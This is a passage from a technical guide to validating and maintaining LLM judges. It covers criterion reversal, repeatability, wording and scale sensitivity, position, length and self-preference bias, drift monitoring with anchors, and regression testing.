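These figures suggest that the judge mostly ignored the criterion, but it may have graded many answers correctly. Nearly all the remaining answers failed both versions (82.4% of all answers for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama), and very few passed both. Failing both can be correct if the reversed criterion is an opposite instead of a negation. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises the patient to see a doctor" and its opposite, "advises the patient not to see a doctor", but it meets the negation, "does not advise the patient to see a doctor". A small model like Mistral 7B could easily have written opposites. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand but don't report how many were sound.

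In a companion test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral write one answer that met it and one that violated it. Over 493 pairs, the judge passed 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. Some of Mistral's answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but the judge still seems to have been poor at telling good answers from bad ones. The judge is also a small model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current judges.

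Newer judges respond to a rubric's content. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked four of them, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, whether AI agents had acted safely. When the researchers replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of the verdicts changed, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". This test is easier to pass than a reversal, because a judge can pass by becoming more lenient in general, even if it changes the wrong verdicts.

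A team that tries a reversal should first split compound criteria, then write the negations by hand. The negation of "names the drug and the dose" is "leaves out the drug, the dose or both", which is harder to judge than two separate criteria. If a judge still fails both versions of a simple criterion, the criterion's definition probably needs work. *PReMISE* (2026) has a useful checklist: a criterion should cover one behavior, not contradict itself, concern something the judge can see, describe concretely what earns a high or low score, and make clear when it applies.

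### Repeating the same judgment

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge can give the same output different verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. One task, SummaC, was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source. The other was to compare answers from MT-Bench. Self-agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha between the three runs:

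| | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 Distill | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-agreement, SummaC** | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| **Self-agreement, MT-Bench** | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| **Balanced accuracy on SummaC, one run** | 59.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| **Majority of three runs** | 61.4% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| **One run without random choices** | 58.4% | 69.3% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

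Turning off the random choices doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. In tests by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, judges with this setting repeated between 64% and 98% of their scores. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that the setting also makes judges less accurate, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points are no larger than the typical variation between runs.

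The majority vote was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single run and cost three times as much. Voting reduces random errors, but it makes a consistent misreading of the rubric more consistent, because it favors whichever verdict the judge usually gives. If the judge is right about a note 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. If the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time.

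Current judges repeat their verdicts more reliably than earlier ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent the same comparisons twice to five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On everyday questions, the judges repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts.

The repetition rate is also the baseline for the other checks. If 12% of verdicts change after a team rewords the rubric, but 9% change when it resends the same prompt, only about 3 percentage points are due to the new wording.

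### Changing the wording

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied small changes in wording with a method from educational testing. In an exam, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability, on how hard the question is, and on how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Item response theory estimates all of these from the students' answers. Here, each graded text takes the place of a student and has a hidden quality, θ. Each version of the judge's prompt takes the place of an exam question. The chance that a text gets a score of at least k is

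P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where βₖ is the quality at which this chance is 50%, and α describes how steeply the chance rises around that point. Suppose that α is 2 and β₄ is 0.5. A text with a quality of 1 then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo in the prompt raised β₄ to 1, the chance would drop to 50%, although the text had not changed.

Choi and colleagues made three new versions of each prompt by adding typos, adding line breaks, or replacing five words with synonyms. Seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and images. The researchers calculated two figures for each criterion. The first, sensitivity to wording, is how much the spread in quality among texts with the same score differs between prompt versions. They accept values below 0.10. The second, reliability, is the share of the variation in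 estimated quality that reflects differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and it should be at least 0.70.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. All seven missed the reliability standard when judging whether a dialogue was understandable (0.34 to 0.53) and whether a chatbot's answer was coherent (0.40 to 0.68). Four of the seven also missed it on the factual consistency of summaries, and four on the correctness of chatbot answers. Reliability was high for images, but every judge was too sensitive to wording on every criterion.

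Low reliability can come from the scale and the data as well as from the judge. Understandability had only two possible scores, and if nearly every dialogue is understandable, the scores can't distinguish between them. A judge that scored texts by length could do very well on both figures, so high reliability doesn't prove that the judge applies the criterion.

More detailed instructions made most judges less sensitive to wording. When GPT-4o scored how natural a dialogue sounded, its sensitivity fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But asking for reasoning made GPT-4o mini more sensitive on all five dialogue criteria, so a team should test such a change on its own judge.

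Weng and colleagues also reworded their safety policy, and three people confirmed that its meaning hadn't changed. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the judges were rerun with the same wording. Moving exceptions into a section at the front changed the most verdicts for three of the four judges. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no changes beyond those seen in reruns. Switching to a lenient policy changed at least 32% of verdicts, which contradicts the researchers' claim that judges react about as strongly to edits that preserve meaning as to edits that change it.

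### Reversing the scale

Kim and colleagues kept every description in the rubric but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They then converted the scores back by subtracting them from 6. Seven judges graded material from five benchmarks, one of which used a ten-point scale.

On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score in 97.7% of cases when nothing changed but in 80.8% after the reversal, a drop of 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Without the repeated, unchanged runs for comparison, the two judges would have looked about equally sensitive to the scale. The drop exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

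The numbers therefore influence the verdict, although some of the errors may be slips caused by the unusual scale, on which 1 is best. Averaging the scores from both directions makes the result less dependent on either one, but it doubles the cost, and the researchers report only that it did not harm agreement with people. The number of points on the scale is a separate choice. Choi and colleagues found higher reliability with five points than with three on all three dialogue criteria they tested, but no consistent further gain with seven.

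### Position and length

Older judges often preferred an answer because of its position. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the answers in 439 comparisons and subtracted the verdict changes that occurred when they repeated a comparison without swapping. The swap changed 37 of every 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older judges, but at most 6 for the five judges from 2026. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. All eight had a position bias, and the swap changed up to 24 of every 100 verdicts.

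Showing the judge the answers in both orders solves this problem. A team can count a win only when the same answer wins both times, and treat the rest as ties. With typed decision models, the team can average the two probabilities. In the tests, this changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

Length is harder to test, because a longer answer often contains more. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians, and the same models then ranked the eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after the researchers controlled for the question, the judge, and the model that wrote the answer. But completeness was one of the criteria, so the judges may have rewarded additional information rather than length itself.

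A team has to add words without adding information to separate the two. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five judges from 2026 switched to the other answer in a meaningful share of cases, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to reward padding. This happened despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore length. Switching may not be a mistake, because the better answers in this test were better only in clarity and coherence, and padding can reduce both.

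Testing the judge with padding added to the better answer, and then to the worse one, reveals whether it favors or penalizes padding. If only the worse answer is padded, a judge that penalizes padding looks accurate, and padding only the better answer hides the opposite bias. For the judge of medical notes in the opening example, the team could lengthen an incomplete note without adding the missing symptom, and the note should still fail. If it passes, the rubric should ask the judge to list the symptoms in the call and look for each one in the note, so that the grade depends less on an overall impression.

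### Favoring its own model's answers

A judge may often prefer its own model's answers because they are the best, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. Ansari and colleagues therefore took the average rank an answer received from the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and its own model ranks it third, the difference is 2.

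| Judge | Places gained from its own model | Comparisons its own answer won |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in the ranking. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked them highest. The judges did not know who had written which answer, so hiding names does not solve the problem. Showing the names slightly reduced the average, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the 200 questions where this was tested. Removing the five written criteria also made little difference. The study can't show which judges were right, because the physicians had not finished their review.

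*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that software can check, such as "no commas", so the correct verdicts were known. Eleven were more likely to wrongly pass their own answers than those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in other models' code.

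Part of that gap may arise because a model that misses a mistake while writing may also miss it while judging. Among problems of similar difficulty for the judges, GPT-5's ratio was mostly between 7 and 15. For a fairer comparison, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes checking whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer more often than a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

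The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the models it grades. If that is impossible, several judges can vote. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model it grades, which can reveal such a bias.

### Separate criteria, and code where possible

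A judge that receives the whole rubric at once may let its impression of one criterion affect the others, which psychologists call a halo effect in human graders. To test for this, a team can add a phone number to a good note, which should change only the verdict on personal information. If the note also fails on clarity, the team can send each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for this reason, citing research on halo effects in people and related effects in LLM judges. But Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with one criterion per call than with all of them together, so it is worth comparing both versions with human grades before paying for the extra calls.

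Code can replace the LLM judge for some criteria. On the instructions that software could check, the 12 judges were right only 81% to 91% of the time, with GPT-5 among the best at 91%. A short program can count commas without error, costs almost nothing, and gives the same result every time. Code is therefore the better choice for checking word limits, required fields, fixed formats, and whether a program passes its tests.

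Code is poorly suited to checking criteria about meaning. A search for words like "disappointed" would miss a product description that says "I returned it twice". Many criteria combine requirements about meaning with ones that code can check, and a team can split them. For "at most 300 words and entirely positive", code can count the words while the judge decides whether the description is positive. For personal information, code can look for phone numbers and email addresses, but the judge still has to check for names and remarks that identify the patient.

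## Keeping the judge aligned after it is in use

A judge that agreed well with human graders in testing may agree with them less on new outputs a few months later. Users may start asking for different things, a provider may replace the model behind the judge, the team may change a grading rule, or the graders may come to expect more. These causes need different fixes.

### Finding out what has changed

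New human grades can show that agreement has fallen, but usually not why. To find the cause, a team also needs old outputs that people have graded, so that it can rerun the judge on them and have people regrade some without seeing the earlier grades.

| What changed | Judge's verdicts on old outputs | People's grades of old outputs | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The outputs** | Same | Same | Revise the judge's prompt with new cases, and add a criterion if the rubric lacks one |
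| **The judge's model** | Different | Same | Return to the old version, or revise the prompt and test it again |
| **The written policy** | Same until the team updates the prompt | Different where the rule changed | Update the criteria and the prompt, and regrade the affected outputs |
| **People's standards** | Same | Different under the same rules | Agree on a standard, write it down, and regrade |

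"Same" means that no more verdicts or grades change than on an ordinary repetition.

Rerunning the judge on the old outputs takes minutes, so it makes sense to do that first. If its verdicts have not changed, people can regrade about 50 of those outputs. If their grades have not changed either, the cause is probably in the new outputs. The graders' reasons for failing the new outputs then help the team decide whether the rubric lacks a criterion or the judge misapplies an existing one.

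Raw agreement can also fall because the mix of good and bad outputs changes, even if the judge handles each kind as well as before. The judge of medical notes in the earlier example catches 80% of bad notes and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. If the share of bad notes rose from 30% to 60%, its agreement with people would drop from 87% to 84%. Coverage and the false failure rate would stay the same, so they are better figures to track.

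### When the outputs change

An unchanged judge can come to agree less with the intended human standard because the cases it sees have changed. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this judge drift and test whether repeated prompt optimization can repair it.

The judge scored streams of 500 turns from conversations with shopping chatbots, rating each turn from 1 to 5. Its error was the average distance between its scores and the human scores. If a judge gives 4 and 2 where people gave 3.5 and 3, its error is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. After turn 214, the mix of high and low human scores changed abruptly. An optimization program could revise the judge's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only turns the judge had already scored.

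One method rewrites only the rubric. In its small version, GPT-5.4 reads up to 21 graded turns and writes 12 new rubrics, six from scratch and six by revising the current one. The program then compares the 12 new rubrics and the current one on five graded turns and keeps the best.

The table shows the median error for one type of stream, with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge. The percentages compare each method with leaving the starting prompt unchanged.

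| Items | Rewriting the rubric | GEPA, then choosing examples |
|---|---|---|
| **164–214, before the shift** | 0.38 (54% better) | 0.41 (51% better) |
| **215–265, just after it** | 0.67 (8% worse) | 0.49 (21% better) |
| **266–417, after the next revision** | 0.72 (4% worse) | 0.51 (26% better) |
| **418–500, after the last revision** | 0.48 (32% better) | 0.51 (27% better) |

The same rubric was in use from item 164 to item 265, so the rise in its error from 0.38 to 0.67 is a clear case of judge drift. The starting prompt's error, estimated from the same figures, fell from about 0.83 to 0.62 after the shift. The rewritten rubric had probably become too specialized in the earlier turns. Kleinkop and colleagues give the same explanation but did not test it.

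The revision at item 265 did not help, possibly because of how the program chose its test cases. It compared the new rubrics on turns from items 96 to 163, all from before the shift. For the revision at item 417, it used turns from items 164 to 265, half of which came after the shift, and the error fell. A team that revises its judge after a change should therefore include recent cases in the set it uses to choose between prompts.

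How much damage the shift did depended on its type. On another type of stream, the error of a larger version of rubric rewriting rose from 0.36 to 1.10, then to 1.33 after the next revision, and ended at 0.44. On a third type, rubric rewriting lost none of its lead over the starting prompt. The researchers tried six methods with the GPT judge and six with a Gemma 4 judge. Pooled over all the streams, every method beat the unchanged prompt at the end, but most led by less than they had before the shift. The best method for one judge was often not the best for the other.

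These results come from one benchmark, with three sampled streams per condition. The program received human scores for every turn immediately, and a team with that much feedback would have little need for a judge. In practice, human grades arrive late, cover a small share of outputs and contain mistakes, so recovery would probably take longer.

### When to revise the prompt

Kleinkop and colleagues compared two ways of triggering a revision. The schedule above makes each wait about 1.5 times as long as the last. This saves money once the judge works well, but a shift late in the stream can go uncorrected for a long time.

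The other trigger starts a revision when the judge's average error over a window of the last 20 or 50 graded turns reaches 0.4 or 0.6, and then empties the window. The researchers tried it with the GPT judge on the type of stream in the table. With the larger version of rubric rewriting, the short window and low threshold did best, with an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the fixed schedule and 0.56 for the long window and high threshold. The short window and low threshold also did best with GEPA, at 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the long window at either threshold.

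The gain may come largely from more frequent revisions, which also cost more, rather than from better timing. The best rubric-rewriting setup had an average error of 0.47, above its own threshold of 0.4, so the trigger must often have fired when nothing had changed. To detect drift, the threshold should be somewhat above the judge's normal error.

### When the model behind the judge changes

Replacing a judge with a newer model can raise or lower its agreement with human scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay scores before and after five model updates and found that agreement clearly changed in four. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.5 raised weighted kappa by 0.03 to 0.06, but replacing 4.5 with 4.6 lowered it by 0.09 to 0.13. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports a more drastic change after Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals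 the same score, and switching to it replaced 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%.

A provider can make such a change without telling anyone. If scores then fall, the team can't tell from the scores alone whether its product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes regularly running the judge on "anchors", old outputs with fixed human grades. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge itself must have changed. (Li calls this "judge drift" too, although here the judge does not stay the same.)

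Checking the anchors too often can cause false alarms, because each test has a small chance of raising one and these chances add up. When Li repeated an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score, it raised an alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Li's method avoids this by keeping a running total for each criterion, starting at 1. To detect a stricter judge, it multiplies the total after each anchor by

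1 + λ(q − g)

Here g measures how far the judge's score is above or below the human grade, q is the average of g before monitoring began, and λ is a weight chosen from earlier results. If q is 0.50, g is 0.40 and λ is 1, the total grows by 10%. As long as the judge stays the same, the factor averages 1, and the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. A second total for each criterion detects a more lenient judge. Five criteria need ten totals, so the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the team checks the totals.

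In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge after 300 of 1,200 items and gave slightly higher scores. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 items or more. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Detecting subtle changes therefore requires many anchors, but a team that knows when its judge's model will change can run the whole anchor set before and after the change.

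The anchors are all old outputs, so a judge can score every one as before and still misjudge a new kind of output. The method also assumes that the human grades remain valid.

### When people's standards change

A change in the written policy is the easiest to handle because the team knows when it happened. Until the team regrades the affected outputs and updates the judge's prompt, a fall in agreement may only mean that the human graders and the judge are following different rules.

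Graders' standards can also shift while the written rules stay the same, as in criteria drift. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* tested how this affects a judge fitted to old ratings. In two waves, usually a few weeks apart, 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas from their own fields from 0 to 10. Each wave contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both waves and served as a control, since any change in its rating had to come from the raters. Participants didn't know in advance that an idea would return.

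After the first wave, an LLM judge fitted to the human ratings selected the six best of 100 ideas for each participant's second wave. These ideas were rated 0.29 points higher on average than the first six. The control idea's rating rose by more, 0.44 points, so the increase does not by itself show that the judge selected better ideas.

The analysis therefore used a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control's rating from the change in the AI ideas' ratings. If a participant's average for AI ideas rises from 4.0 to 4.5 and the control's rating rises from 6 to 7, the corrected change is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Across all participants, the corrected change was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. After this correction for changes in the raters, fitting the judge to the first wave showed no detectable gain.

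The paper's conclusion that the gains were temporary goes further than its data. The control's rise was not statistically significant (its interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01), so the raters may not have become more lenient. The corrected interval also allows for a real gain of almost half a point. And no second-wave ideas came from the original, unfitted judge, so it is unclear whether fitting ever helped.

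Familiarity could also have raised the control's rating, in which case the correction would subtract too much. On the other hand, nearly half of the second-wave AI ideas had already appeared in the first wave. Without these repeated ideas, the raw gain was 0.57 and the corrected gain was 0.12, which was still far from significant.

Individual ratings vary considerably, even when the same person rates the same idea twice. The intraclass correlation between a participant's two overall ratings of an idea was only 0.59, and a single person's rating had to change by more than about 4.4 points before it could confidently be considered a real change. A team should therefore repeat several outputs per grader rather than one.

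The relative weights participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change measurably. If graders become stricter but value the same things, adjusting the judge's scores or pass mark may be enough. If they start to value different things, the team has to revise the criteria.

### Keeping old successes while fixing new failures

Revising a judge's prompt to correct some mistakes can break verdicts that used to be right. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) measured this effect in two small models performing ordinary application tasks. Adding general rules to the prompt raised Qwen 2.5 7B's success at extracting data from 4 to 22 of 30 cases, but lowered its success at answering questions from supplied documents from 26 to 9 of 30. The same rules slightly improved Llama 3 8B's results on both tasks, so the effect of an edit on one model was a poor guide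 to its effect on another.

These were not judge prompts, and Commey generated some of the test cases from templates. But a judge with several criteria in one prompt faces the same risk. For example, an instruction to be stricter about missing symptoms might also make the judge fail more notes for clarity.

As a precaution, software teams usually keep a regression set of old cases and rerun it after every change. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) describes a tool that adds to such a set as the user finds mistakes. When the user marks an output as wrong and explains why, the tool generates three similar cases for the user to label. It then suggests a change to the prompt, adds the new cases to the set, and runs the revised prompt on the whole set.

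In their study, 16 people wrote prompts for moderating comments on a student forum or restaurant reviews, which is close to what a judge does. Each participant spent up to ten minutes with the full tool and up to ten with a version that offered no generated cases or suggestions. With the full tool, their test sets grew to an average of 14.2 cases, compared with 7.9, and 52% of the cases exposed a mistake, compared with 27%. Prompts written with the full tool also matched the participants' own labels on 20 separate comments more closely, with an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of problematic comments caught) of 0.69, compared with 0.56.

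Because the full tool also suggested edits, the study can't show how much of this gain came from the larger test sets. It was also too short to show whether people can maintain such a set for months. One participant already worried that the set would keep growing and wanted to hide cases whose results never changed.

When a team compares two versions of a judge, it should count the verdicts that change in each direction. Suppose a new prompt corrects eight verdicts in the regression set but introduces five new errors. The judge gets three more verdicts right overall, but a split of eight to five could easily be chance, and the new errors may include approving an answer with a wrong dose. The team should read all 13 changed verdicts before choosing a version.

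### A maintenance routine

Kong and colleagues describe one of the most detailed published routines for keeping judges aligned, used for Netflix's judges of recommendation texts. At least three people grade each text in a weekly sample of about 300. The sample includes texts that passed at once, passed after a revision or were dropped by the system, with extra weight on new titles, where problems are likely to appear first.

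The company compares both the judge and each human rater with the majority grade. It raises an alert if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure. If three raters have coverage of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.78, the average is 0.84, the standard deviation is 0.06, and the judge needs at least 0.72. This relative limit allows for weeks with difficult texts. But if the raters score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, the limit drops to 0.44, and a poor judge can pass because the raters disagree. Adding a fixed minimum would prevent that.

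During a five-week test, the judges never triggered an alert, so the company has not yet had to use its retuning procedure in live operation. In the weekly reviews, raters still found texts that met every required criterion but read oddly, and comparisons between stand-up specials that shared labels but came from very different cultural settings. Such faults may not lower agreement between raters and judges, since both may be applying an incomplete rubric correctly. When a pattern recurs, the company revises the guidelines for both. A person approves each new rubric, and the old one stays available in case the team needs to return to it.

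A smaller team could adapt this routine to its medical notes as follows:

1. **Grade new outputs every week.** Draw about 50 notes at random and have people grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Store each grade with its reason and the version of the criteria, and each verdict with the version of the prompt and model.
2. **Compare people and judge once a month.** With about 200 new grades, calculate coverage and the false failure rate with their intervals. Even at this pace, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm in about 46% of years (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46), so confirm an alarm with extra grades before changing anything.
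3. **Add to the regression set afterward.** Once the new notes have served as a test, the judge's mistakes and some of its correct verdicts can join the old cases. Next month's notes then become the new held-out set.
4. **Repeat some old notes.** Mix about 50 of them into the graders' work every few months. If ten grades change and nine of them go from pass to fail, the standard has probably become stricter, because chance alone would produce such a lopsided split only about 2% of the time.
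5. **Test every change before using it.** Run the regression set whenever the prompt or the model changes, and keep the previous version. Commey advises teams to fix the exact model version where the provider allows it, so that they can choose when to update.

The team also needs a rule for reopening the criteria, or it will either rewrite them after every odd case or never touch them. It could reopen them when the policy changes, when repeated notes show a shift in one direction, or when people fail three notes in a month for a reason that no criterion covers. A single serious fault that the rubric allows, such as a wrong dose, should also be enough. If people fail a note for a reason that the rubric already covers, the team should revise the judge's prompt instead of the criteria.
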